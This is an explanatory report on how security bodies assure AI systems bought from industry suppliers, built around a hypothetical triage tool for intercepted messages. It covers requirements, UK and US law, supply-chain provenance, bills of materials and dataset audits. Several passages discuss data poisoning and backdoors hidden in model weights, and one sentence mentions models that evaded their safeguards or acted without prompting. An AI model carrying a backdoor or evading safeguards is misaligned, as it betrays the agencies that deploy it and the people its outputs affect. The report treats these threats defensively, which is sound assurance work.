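# Assuring AI systems that industry suppliers build for national security use

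## What a security body buys and what it can no longer see

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence that companies have designed, trained or run for them. The security body is responsible for what the system does but often cannot inspect how it works. It must still judge whether the system is secure, lawful, ethical and good enough for the job. Practitioners call the work of making that judgement assurance.

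*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024) defines an AI system as third-party if at least one stage of its lifecycle happens partly or wholly outside the organisation that will use it. Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald wrote the study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The AI lifecycle covers design, data collection, training, testing, deployment, updates and retirement. The deploying body is the organisation that uses the system and answers for its results, and a supplier is a company that provides the system or a part of it.

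This broad definition covers a decision aid that a defence contractor builds to order, a free model that an agency downloads and runs on its own machines, and a tool that one intelligence agency makes for another. Powell and Oswald distinguish these cases by who the outsiders are, how many there are, what relationship they have with the deploying body, and how much of the lifecycle they control. The outsiders may be universities, start-ups, multinational technology firms or large defence contractors, and often several of these work on one system. The relationship may be a formal partnership, an ordinary commercial purchase, or nothing at all. An outsider may only label some training data, or may do everything, including running the finished model on its own servers.

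A close relationship with a supplier does not guarantee that an agency can inspect the supplier's model. An agency with a large contract and regular meetings may only be able to type questions to the model. Another agency may use an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, and examine those weights for as long as it likes without ever speaking to the maker. An agency's relationships also tend to be weaker further down the supply chain. It may have trusted the prime contractor, which holds the contract, for years and not know the firms that supply that contractor.

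As a hypothetical example, a triage tool ranks intercepted messages so that an intelligence agency's analysts read the most important ones first. A prime contractor sells the tool, but it runs on another company's foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt or build on), which a subcontractor has tuned for the task. All three companies have shaped the tool, but the agency has a contract only with the prime contractor.

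### Why security bodies buy, and how much

Governments are short of the people and money to build such systems themselves. In *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024), a companion brief, Powell and Oswald write that British agencies need industry to keep up with the most capable AI, and that a company may be the only source of the most advanced systems. Much of Britain's leading AI talent works in specialist firms and start-ups, outside the big contractors from which the defence ministry has traditionally bought, according to Di Cooke's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

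The American purchases are the largest on the public record. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and described its policy as "commercial-first" (CDAO, 2025). Agreements to put companies' models on classified networks followed in May 2026. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some early accounts list seven because Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic is missing from the list after a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military may do with its models.

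Everyday use has grown faster still. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened to more than 3 million personnel in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The War Department counted 1.3 million users in the first five months. By late September, more than 2 million people were using it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

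British buying is smaller and spread over more firms. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) named 26 suppliers, 14 of them small or medium-sized British companies, to a framework for AI that supports battlefield decisions, mainly for the army's ASGARD programme. The framework sets which firms may compete for later orders. Its ceiling is £180 million over the first four years, with no commitment to spend any of it. CSIS gives the value as £900 million, probably by adding together the five lots in the tender. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025) lists £180 million against each lot but notes that lots may share the value, so the ceiling for the whole framework is still £180 million.

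Britain is also trying to buy faster. CSIS notes that since April 2026, software and AI can go through a three-month procurement process, whereas contracts above £20 million used to take six and a half years on average. The old process was too slow, but three months leaves little time to find out how a supplier made its product.

### What drops out of view at each stage

Much of the public evidence about this loss of oversight comes from a study by Powell and Oswald with a fairly narrow base. Between June and September 2023 they reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held one workshop with 11 industry representatives who knew AI assurance in national security. The interviewees are anonymous, and according to the footnotes, several of the sharpest remarks on data and security come from government interviews on a single day, 5 July. Powell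 and Oswald did not test their proposals on a real system. They did not examine particular technologies or statutes, or whether security bodies should buy or build in general, and they want more technical work, above all on security. Because they did not count how often supplied systems fall short, the study is good evidence of what insiders worried about in 2023 but provides little evidence of how often those worries come true.

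The agency loses evidence with each stage of the triage tool's development that happens elsewhere. If the tool is designed elsewhere, the agency may see none of the reasoning about what makes a message important, which mistakes matter most and what sort of attacker to expect. It then has less evidence on ethics, because a judgement about whom the tool may treat unfairly leaves little trace in the finished product. It also has less evidence on security, because a body that oversees only the deployment cannot have security built in from the start, as it could if it controlled the design, and must instead attack the finished system to see what breaks.

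Interviewees worried most about the data stage. One government representative called provenance, the record of where data came from and who has held or changed it, the "biggest issue" for third-party AI. Provenance affects security, law, ethics and performance. Someone may have poisoned the training data by planting examples that distort what the model learns. The supplier may have collected the data without a legal right to it, or in ways the agency could not defend in public. And if the subcontractor tuned the triage tool on tidy written English, the agency has no evidence of how well it works on slang, dialect or bad transcriptions. Suppliers are often reluctant to open their datasets, partly because they fear copyright claims.

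When a company trains the model, the deploying body may also not know which earlier models went into the product, who had access to the weights, or whether anyone planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Officials told Powell and Oswald that they also worried about not knowing who else uses a model. This is a concern for the triage tool because a hostile service that can buy the same foundation model can practise against it.

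*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill now before the US Senate that would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report their security practices, who has access to model weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. Individual contracts may already require some of this information, but the Pentagon probably cannot count on getting all of it, since senators would otherwise have little reason to propose the bill.

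A supplier usually cannot reproduce the conditions in which an agency will use its product, and for the triage tool it may never have seen a real intercept. Testing may therefore not be the easiest stage to hand over, even though suppliers already test their products and are glad to share good scores. A police lawyer told Powell and Oswald that the danger is a product that does many things passably but does not excel at the one thing the customer needs. Citing the researchers Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, they add that guarantees that hold for each component may fail once the components are combined, especially if each company assumed a different attacker when it tested. The triage tool could therefore fail even if the foundation model, the tuning and the contractor's software each passed.

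Deployment can also move outside the deploying body, when the supplier hosts the system. The body then depends on the supplier's account of where the computers are, who maintains them and which country's law applies. These details matter legally because warrants and data-protection rules limit where an intercepted message may go and who may handle it. They also affect the body's control over the system. CSIS warns that undisclosed foreign components can bring conflicting export rules into a British system and give attackers a way in.

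If a supplier retrains or replaces the model, the agency's test results for the old version are much weaker evidence about the new one. Even an unchanged model can drift, meaning that its performance changes as its inputs or surroundings change. In Cooke's example, a system that tested well fails six months later.

A supplied system is not necessarily worse than one built in-house. Government teams also lose records, test badly and download other people's models. But the deploying body cannot check a supplier's work as directly as it can check its own team's. Powell and Oswald say only that, with less direct oversight, such systems may fall short of what high-stakes work requires.

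### Why suppliers and buyers leave the gap open

Powell and Oswald attribute the difficulty to three "governance challenges", one of which is unequal information and skills. Government bodies often understand the technology less well than the companies selling it, and one industry interviewee thought ignorance in the defence and security sector was the biggest single obstacle to buying systems that work. The interviewee had a commercial interest, but a 2025 inquiry by the UK Parliament's Defence Committee, cited by CSIS, similarly found that AI expertise had limited influence on buying decisions. A shortage of qualified reviewers makes the problem worse. Suppliers also told the CETaS researchers that they lack specific guidance on what government wants, and that for sensitive uses they can discuss the work fully only through staff with security clearance.

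Suppliers also withhold information for business reasons. A company's training data and methods may be its main commercial advantage, and disclosing them could help a rival or invite a lawsuit. Suppliers also tend to use documentation to promote the product, leaving customers to discover its limits. A supplier in high demand with no close substitute can decline to answer questions and still win the contract.

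An agency may lack information about a system because its staff can't interpret what the supplier hands over, or because the supplier hands over too little. These two causes look alike to the agency but need different remedies. Hiring engineers helps the agency understand what it receives, but doesn't make the supplier disclose more. That takes bargaining power, contract terms or an arrangement for showing secrets to a few trusted people.

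Customer and supplier have also not agreed who should carry out which safeguards and checks. With the triage tool, the foundation model's developer might leave testing on intercepts to whoever adapts the model. The subcontractor might assume that the developer has already looked for backdoors, and the prime contractor might check that the software runs and leave legal questions to the agency. Each assumption is sensible, but together they leave some of the work undone. Responsibility can also be unclear inside the agency, where an approver may hesitate to take responsibility for a system that no single person fully understands.

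The last of these three causes is probably the easiest to fix, because the parties can write down who does what before they sign a contract. The conflict of motives is likely to last longest, and it grows as an agency comes to depend more on a few suppliers. This is one reason the War Department says it wants to avoid being locked in to any one supplier.

### What assurance means

Powell and Oswald define assurance as the processes for evaluating and communicating, throughout a system's lifecycle, how far it does what it should and nothing it should not, respects the deploying body's values and established ethical principles, and is lawful and suited to its use. The definition includes communication because the official who approves the triage tool will not have run the tests and has to rely on what others report. They propose a structured document, the system card, for this reporting.

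The wording of the first part differs between the two documents. In the full study, the test is whether a system does everything "it says it is going to do", while the Powell and Oswald brief has "the supplier says". Read strictly, either wording would let a supplier set the standard for judging its own system. A tool can do everything the supplier promised and still be wrong for the agency, so assurance has to rely heavily on the requirement that the system suit its actual use.

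The people interviewed for the CETaS study agreed that assurance does not remove risk. Some security officials avoid the word "assurance" because it can suggest more confidence than the evidence supports. In the United States, "risk management" is the more common term.

Third-party assurance is assurance by an outside assessor who is neither the supplier nor the deploying body. It differs from assurance of a third-party system, which the agency's own staff can carry out, for example by examining the triage tool. An independent laboratory that examines a model the agency built itself is providing third-party assurance, though the system is not a third-party one. The two can also go together, and CSIS wants the Ministry of Defence to be able to buy testing and monitoring from accredited outside firms, separately from the AI itself.

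All public bodies that buy AI face some version of these problems, but Powell and Oswald argue that in national security, tolerance for error is lower and the bar for robustness, security and compliance is higher. They don't explain why at length, but the triage tool illustrates several reasons. If it ranks a message about an attack too low, an analyst may never read it. If it ranks a harmless message too high, the state looks further into someone's private life without good cause, and in Britain such intrusion must be necessary and proportionate. Capable opponents also have a strong incentive to learn what the tool overlooks. Secrecy removes a check that other services can rely on, because a person whose messages the tool wrongly flags will probably never know, whereas someone wrongly refused welfare will usually notice and can appeal.

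Security bodies also buy AI for low-stakes work. Pentagon staff can use ChatGPT to fill in travel forms, as Vincent reports, and a mistake there wastes someone's afternoon. Powell and Oswald therefore want the evidence an agency demands to vary with the stakes of each use.

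## Setting the requirements before choosing a supplier

An agency should write its requirements before it looks at products, so that a supplier's promises do not become the standard. In the system card that Powell and Oswald propose, the deploying body completes the part on users, purpose and legal basis without input from industry.

### Turning a mission into tests

The agency first has to settle who will use the triage tool, how often and for what, because nobody can test a product against a mission like "find the messages that matter". Suppose the agency collects 100,000 messages a day, of which about 200 are important, and its 40 analysts can read a total of 2,000 a day. The tool's purpose is then to choose which 2,000 messages the analysts read.

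The agency also lists what nobody may do with the tool. It might forbid staff to delete low-ranked messages unread, or to treat a message's score as a measure of how suspicious its sender is. Powell and Oswald want the card to show whether the deploying body has repurposed the system, for example by using the triage tool to sort reports from informants.

The next requirement is the operational design domain, which for the triage tool might cover typed messages and machine transcripts in eight named languages, but not photographs or other languages. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, requires project teams to define how a system should respond to inputs that it was not designed for but can reasonably be expected to receive. The agency could require the tool to pass such inputs to a person without ranking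 them.

Setting a tolerable error rate takes more care, because overall accuracy is a useless measure here. A tool that called every message unimportant would be right 99.8% of the time but miss all 200 that matter. A better measure is the share of important messages that are among the 2,000 the analysts read. At 95%, the tool finds 190 and misses 10 a day. The analysts also read 1,810 messages that don't matter, and even a perfect tool would only reduce that to 1,800 unless they read fewer messages overall.

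Whether 95% is good enough depends partly on the alternative. Powell and Oswald want the deploying body to explain why AI is preferable to non-AI options and to compare it with the current method. Suppose analysts now use keyword searches, which find 150 of the 200 important messages among the 2,000 they read. A tool that finds 140 is then not worth buying. JSP 936 has a similar principle, "Globally At Least Equivalent", for cases where the old method's performance targets are still acceptable.

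The agency also needs to know how much of its work would depend on the tool, or how "load bearing" the tool would be, in Powell and Oswald's phrase. If analysts stop practising keyword searches, an outage would leave them with 100,000 messages and no quick way to sort them. The agency might therefore require the supplier to restore service within an hour, or it might keep the old method in working order.

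Under JSP 936, each requirement should come with a way to demonstrate it and a measure of acceptable performance, both in testing and in use. Machine learning makes requirements harder to demonstrate. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, and back again. According to the directive, this link often breaks when a system learns its behaviour from data. Teams must then show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. An agency that buys a model may not see the algorithm or the data requirements, so it has to rely mostly on tests of what the model does.

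### Legal checks that only the agency can make

A supplier has its own legal duties, for example over the data and intellectual property it uses, but it cannot decide whether an agency may lawfully use its product. In Britain, the agency must first identify the statutory function that the product serves. The Security Service Act 1989 sets out the functions of MI5, the domestic security service. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 does the same for MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

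The agency must then check the tool against its warrants, which the supplier will probably never see, and against the safeguards in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act governs how the agency obtains and handles communications. If a warrant allows staff to examine messages only for counter-terrorism, the agency can't also use the tool to look for tax fraud in them. Powell and Oswald's card also has a place to note whether anyone will need to use the output in legal proceedings, since the agency would then have to keep suitable records from the start.

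Deciding whether an intrusion into someone's privacy is necessary and proportionate takes judgement. It is necessary if the agency needs it for a lawful aim, and proportionate if the expected gain justifies it and less intrusive means would not achieve the aim. Powell and Oswald point out that assurance can supply facts for this judgement, such as what data a system uses and what it outputs.

The triage tool's figures show how these facts help. With keyword searches, analysts open 1,850 irrelevant messages a day to find 150 important ones. With the tool, they open 1,810 to find 190, so they find 40 more important messages for about the same intrusion. The agency could also use the tool to read less. If the tool ranked the same 150 important messages among its top 1,000, analysts could open only those 1,000 and read 1,000 fewer irrelevant messages each day. However, the model processes all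 100,000 messages and may infer more from each than a keyword search can, so the agency has to weigh that intrusion too. The supplier can help establish the numbers, but it has no authority to decide whether they justify the intrusion.

### Why law and ethics are kept apart

An official told Powell and Oswald that legal and ethical questions often end up in the same document. An academic they interviewed said, "Just because it is legal, doesn't mean it is moral". Their card separates the two kinds of question because they want reviewers to establish that a use is lawful and then consider whether it is also ethical.

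The two reviews also work differently. JSP 936 acknowledges that teams will almost always have to balance one ethical principle against another. An agency may reasonably accept a tool that is harder to explain if it makes fewer mistakes, but it can't offset a breach of a warrant with a good score for fairness. Clear legal records also matter because an inquiry may later want the completed card as evidence. The reviews can't be fully separated, because privacy matters to both proportionality and ethics. Powell and Oswald therefore want ethical principles that support the legal ones.

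When Powell and Oswald wrote in January 2024, Britain's national security bodies had not agreed on a common list of principles. The Ministry of Defence has five: human-centricity (assessing a system's effects on people), responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. GCHQ lists four ethical challenges: fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy. Powell and Oswald used GCHQ's list as a stand-in and urged the agencies to settle on principles that the people doing the assurance could apply.

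Suppliers can do little with a short list of words that nobody has defined. GCHQ divides fairness into fairness of data, design and outcomes, which is already more practical. For the triage tool, fair data might mean enough examples of each dialect, and fair outcomes might mean that harmless messages from speakers of one dialect are not read far more often than those from speakers of other dialects.

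### JSP 936 and its five risk levels

JSP 936 applies to the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, not to the civilian intelligence agencies, but it is the most detailed public British example of such requirements. Teams must assess ethical risk at the start of a project, and again whenever a change in its scope or outputs might alter the risk. They give the project one of five risk ratings based on the likelihood and impact of harm, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

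| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Severe | The same |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate | The part of defence that runs the project, such as the army, which may delegate the decision |
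| Minor | The same |

A cheap project can therefore go to ministers if its ethical risk is high enough. The directive also singles out weapons uses and "novel and contentious" applications for special attention. It does not cover low-risk office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot.

The rating reflects residual risk, which the directive defines as the severity of a risk when safeguards are in place and working as intended. This makes sense for a finished system, but early in a project, a team that is too optimistic about a safeguard will rate the project's risk too low and may send it to a less senior approver. With a bought system, much of the evidence about safeguards comes from a supplier that would also prefer the easier approval route. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well teams guard against this. The risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of the directive is not public, according to the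 AI Knowledge Tree, a set of discussion cards made with the ministry's research laboratory.

The directive requires the same confidence in bought systems as in systems built in or for the ministry. It notes that this is harder to achieve with AI than with ordinary software, and that teams may have to do extra assurance work themselves where evidence is missing. Teams must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver the product. A supplier that builds on other companies' software must give compelling reasons why this has not undermined confidence in the result. The team must document where training and test data came from, and whether its use was lawful and ethical. Contracts should cover ownership of data, algorithms, models and tests, and access to them over the life of the system.

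Another rule would apply to many purchases of American models. When the ministry uses AI developed outside Britain, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if British staff train it further. If the armed forces bought the triage tool, this officer would have to assess the foreign company that developed the foundation model as well as the British prime contractor.

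These demands may be less strict in practice than on paper. The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development in late 2024. Teams that cannot comply must assess and manage the extra risk. By 2025 each major part of the ministry had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The appointments put someone in charge but reveal little about how many projects meet the requirements.

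### What American law requires

The US Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), ordered the Pentagon to develop one assessment framework for AI models across the department. The section belongs to the annual defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025. It sets four deadlines:

- By 1 June 2026, the Pentagon forms a team from across the department, under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.
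- By 1 January 2027, it names organisations to lead on AI in particular fields.
- By 1 June 2027, the team completes the framework.
- By 1 January 2028, the department finishes assessing all its major AI systems.

The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, documentation of how developers made each model, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, much as Powell and Oswald recommend.

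The definition of a "major" system can exclude high-risk tools that have few users. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users. The triage tool, with 40 analysts, does not, although its mistakes could do far more harm. The department could still apply the framework to smaller systems, but the law doesn't require it to assess them by 2028.

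The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two sections on the intelligence agencies. Section 6602 directs their chief information and AI officers to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse, and to adopt policies and contract terms that support reuse. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of publicly available models in classified settings, covering nine qualities, including performance, safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Reuse could spare a second agency some testing, but a tool that works on one agency's messages may do worse on another's.

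Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon formed its team by June 2026, or how far the intelligence agencies have carried out sections 6602 and 6603. The Pentagon may not have enough staff for the work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who must lead the new team, also oversees the Pentagon's work on the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office for that work had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called for action on this shortage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also recommends clearer roles and a set meeting schedule for the forum where Pentagon bodies discuss such problems.

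To speed up adoption, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for buyers to favour suppliers that can get their latest models into use within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A buyer might manage a useful check in that time if its requirements and tests are ready, but probably not if it starts writing them on release day. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary, criticises the strategy for treating testing and security approval as obstacles that officials can waive.

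The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for national security AI no longer applies. It had banned some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed closer scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. President Trump revoked the memorandum behind it and "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no comparable framework to protect people's rights.

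NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. It is not publicly clear whether officials met these deadlines, and they may keep some of the testing methods classified. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines each word but gives no figures, so an agency still has to decide how much robustness is enough.

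### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 shows what can happen when a requirement lacks a clear measure. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo gives buyers three templates for applying two White House principles to large language models: one for choosing what to ask of suppliers, one for the solicitation and one for the contract. The memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory, but buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

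The unbiased AI principles come from a 2025 executive order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), written by the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply them. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. Under ideological neutrality, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vought exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too, so a classified triage tool might not be required to follow them.

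The government's reason is that federal staff need reliable answers, free of what it regards as harmful ideological bias. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that ideological tuning makes a model less objective. Any security body, whatever its politics, has good reason to be concerned about this, because an analyst may never notice if a developer has quietly trained a model to play down certain facts.

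*Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the January strategy's "model objectivity" criterion is undefined. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also criticises the criterion in *Tech leader*. He accepts that military AI must be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. The October guidance is more specific, but it doesn't fully answer these criticisms.

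Truth-seeking is easier to test than neutrality. If the triage tool gave a short reason for each ranking, the agency could check how many of those reasons the message supported, and how often the tool flagged uncertainty about a garbled transcript. One way to test neutrality, which Vought mentions, is to use pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, the agency could ask for the best case for each of two opposing policies and compare the answers. A difference may reveal bias, or one policy may have more evidence behind it. The test also can't show what the developer intended, and the definition depends on intention.

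Agencies may learn more about intention from documents than from tests. Vought tells agencies to request at least the supplier's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. They can also ask about training, hidden instructions to the model, content filters and the results of bias tests. But he acknowledges that a reseller may have little of this unless the original developer cooperates, which would be a problem for the triage tool's prime contractor.

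Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the White House guidance "relatively limited" because it bans no particular model and mainly requires information. That is a fair description of what the guidance requires, but Vought also wants agencies to make these terms a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier could then lose its contract for violating a standard that has no threshold. Buyers could reduce this risk by agreeing with suppliers on the test questions and the pass mark before they sign.

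### Four requirements for the triage tool

The agency can now write requirements that a supplier could pass or fail. The thresholds below are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

| Area | Requirement | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Senders cannot easily disguise important messages | Testers reword 500 important messages that the tool had placed in the top 2,000 | No more than 25 drop out of the top 2,000 |
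| Law | The tool ranks only messages that a warrant allows it to process | Testers feed in 5,000 messages that no warrant covers | None reaches the model |
| Ethics | No language group bears far more needless intrusion than the rest | Share of each group's unimportant messages that the tool puts in the top 2,000 | No group exceeds 1.25 times the overall share |
| Performance | Analysts see the important messages | Share of important messages in the top 2,000, on real intercepts that analysts have labelled | At least 95% overall and 90% in each language |

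The performance threshold is well above the 75% that keyword searches achieve, because the tool brings new costs and risks that a small gain wouldn't justify. The separate figure for each language stops a supplier from making up for poor results in a rare language with good ones in English.

The legal requirement covers only one condition of lawful use, and the agency must still judge necessity and proportionality itself. Even with zero failures on the 5,000 test messages, and assuming those messages are typical, the agency can be only 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.06%. If 1,000 such messages arrived each day, that rate would let one through roughly every other day. Blocking them with ordinary access-control software before they reach the model would be wiser, because the agency's engineers can inspect that code line by line.

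For ethics, the overall share of unimportant messages in the top 2,000 would be about 1.8% if the tool just met its performance target. The limit for any one group would be 1.25 times that, or about 2.3%. No law or technical standard sets the 1.25 figure, so the agency has to choose it and should be ready to explain why it would accept a gap of that size between two groups of people who have done nothing wrong.

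## Tracing where the data, models and components came from

Once an agency has written its requirements, it can ask how each supplier made its product. An industry interviewee told Powell and Oswald that verifying a large data supply chain isn't easy, but "that is the cost of doing things in defence and security". The agency and its suppliers have to do this together because neither has all the information.

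### How to map a supply chain

The agency begins the supply-chain part of Powell and Oswald's system card by recording, for each stage of the lifecycle, whether government or industry led the work, which organisation did it, and whom to contact there. If the organisation has more than 100 people, the card should also name the department. Each contact's entry describes what that person did on the project and which parts of the card they will help to complete. For sensitive uses, at least one contact from industry should ideally have security clearance. The agency will need these names if the system causes harm and someone has to find out why.

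The card then records provenance in five layers:

- **Data:** what the developers trained on, where they got it, how it has changed since, and any audits of it.
- **Hardware:** what equipment the system relies on and how the supplier obtained it.
- **Computing service:** who provides the computing power, and how the system will keep getting it.
- **Models:** every model in the product, with its earlier versions.
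- **System:** how the supplier combined these parts, and any component not yet listed.

Hardware and computing matter most when the agency's work depends on the system, because an interrupted supply could stop that work. The agency should also record what it could not find out, whom it asked and when. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether a blank entry means there was no problem or nobody checked.

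### Where the triage tool's record breaks off

Suppose the subcontractor tuned the triage tool on 300,000 labelled messages. It bought 200,000 from one data seller and 60,000 from another, and its own staff wrote the remaining 40,000. A cloud company hosts the finished tool. The agency's map might look like this:

| Part of the tool | What the record shows | Where it breaks off | What the agency can do |
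|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking software, from the prime contractor | Source code and a list of software libraries | Who wrote some of the free libraries | Inspect the code and check the libraries for known flaws |
| Foundation model, from an American developer | Version, release date and licence | Training data, which the developer describes only as "public and licensed" | Ask for a confidential briefing, test more heavily or choose another model |
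| Tuning, by the subcontractor | Training settings and the tuned weights | Access logs, which start three weeks after tuning began | Have the subcontractor repeat the tuning with full logs |
| 200,000 messages from the first seller | Contracts with the apps that supplied them | Whether the apps' users agreed to the sale | Have lawyers read the apps' terms |
| 60,000 messages from the second seller | An invoice from a broker | The broker, who won't name any sources | Have the subcontractor tune a version without them |
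| Hosting, by the cloud company | Location of the servers and who maintains them | Origin of some components | Ask for purchase records or move the tool to the agency's servers |

The agency can trace 240,000 of the 300,000 messages, or 80%, to a named source. If a version of the tool tuned without the other 60,000 still meets the performance requirement, the agency should use that version. But the second seller may have supplied most of the examples in two rare languages. If that version finds only 84% of important messages in those languages, short of the required 90%, the agency has to buy replacement data, remove the languages from the tool's operational design domain or keep data that it cannot trace.

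The foundation model is harder to deal with, because the agency has no contract with its developer and must send its questions through the prime contractor, which may know little more than the agency does. A subcontractor can feasibly repeat the tuning, but no agency can expect a developer to retrain a foundation model just to produce better records.

### What a bill of materials can establish

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, published guidelines for AI versions of these lists. The guidelines group the minimum contents into seven clusters: the bill itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. They are voluntary, so an agency that wants a bill has to ask for one.

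For each model, the bill should name the producer and the earlier models it was built from. The triage tool's bill would list the American foundation model as well as the subcontractor's tuned version. The bill should also describe where data flows, including to outside services, and link to documentation that may show whether anyone logs users' inputs or trains on them. An agency that feeds intercepted messages into a product needs to know if either happens. The tool's ordinary software needs a bill too, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises buyers to request one.

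A bill of materials records what its author knew or chose to disclose. The G7 guidelines distinguish the author of a bill from the producer of a component, because they may be different organisations. A prime contractor that writes the entry for the foundation model may simply copy what the model's developer has published.

Published information about AI models is often incomplete. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.9 million models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. They then used a program to build a bill of materials from the public page of each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the required fields, which do little more than identify the model, but information on limitations, safety risks and responsible use was often sparse or missing. The researchers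 checked whether information was present, but not whether it was true. An agency may get more information from a supplier it pays, but it will probably face the same gaps if it downloads a free model.

### What hashes, signatures and audits prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the hash. When the tuned weights arrive at the cloud company, the agency can compute their hash and compare it with the one the subcontractor reported. A match shows that the files are the same. The agency should get the subcontractor's hash by a separate route, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it.

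A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The subcontractor signs with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the subcontractor signs a bill of materials that includes the weights' hash, the agency can verify both the bill and the weights.

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since the key's holder signed it, but not that the file was sound to begin with. If an employee planted a backdoor in the weights before the subcontractor signed them, the hash and signature would still match. A thief with the private key could also sign a harmful file. A tuned model's hash can't identify the foundation model it was built from, because tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash.

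Some newer tools create evidence during training. AIBoMGen, one of several that Erfan and colleagues describe, produces a signed bill of materials as a model trains, with hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment. AICert ties the training settings and dataset hashes to a proof that relies on secure hardware. Such tools could show that the subcontractor trained on a particular file of 300,000 messages, but not that the second seller obtained its 60,000 messages lawfully. Suppliers also have to run them during training, so the tools can't fill gaps in an existing model's records.

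The agency needs a dataset audit to learn about the messages themselves. An auditor examines their contents, sources and licences. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 of the 300,000 messages at random. If the subcontractor had no right to use 3% of them, about 30 will turn up in the sample, which is enough to reveal the problem. Sabotage is harder to catch. If an attacker planted 300 messages, or one in every thousand, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The auditor would have to read about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of including even one, and might not recognise it. The agency therefore has to test the model for backdoors as well.

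### Chinese models inside other companies' products

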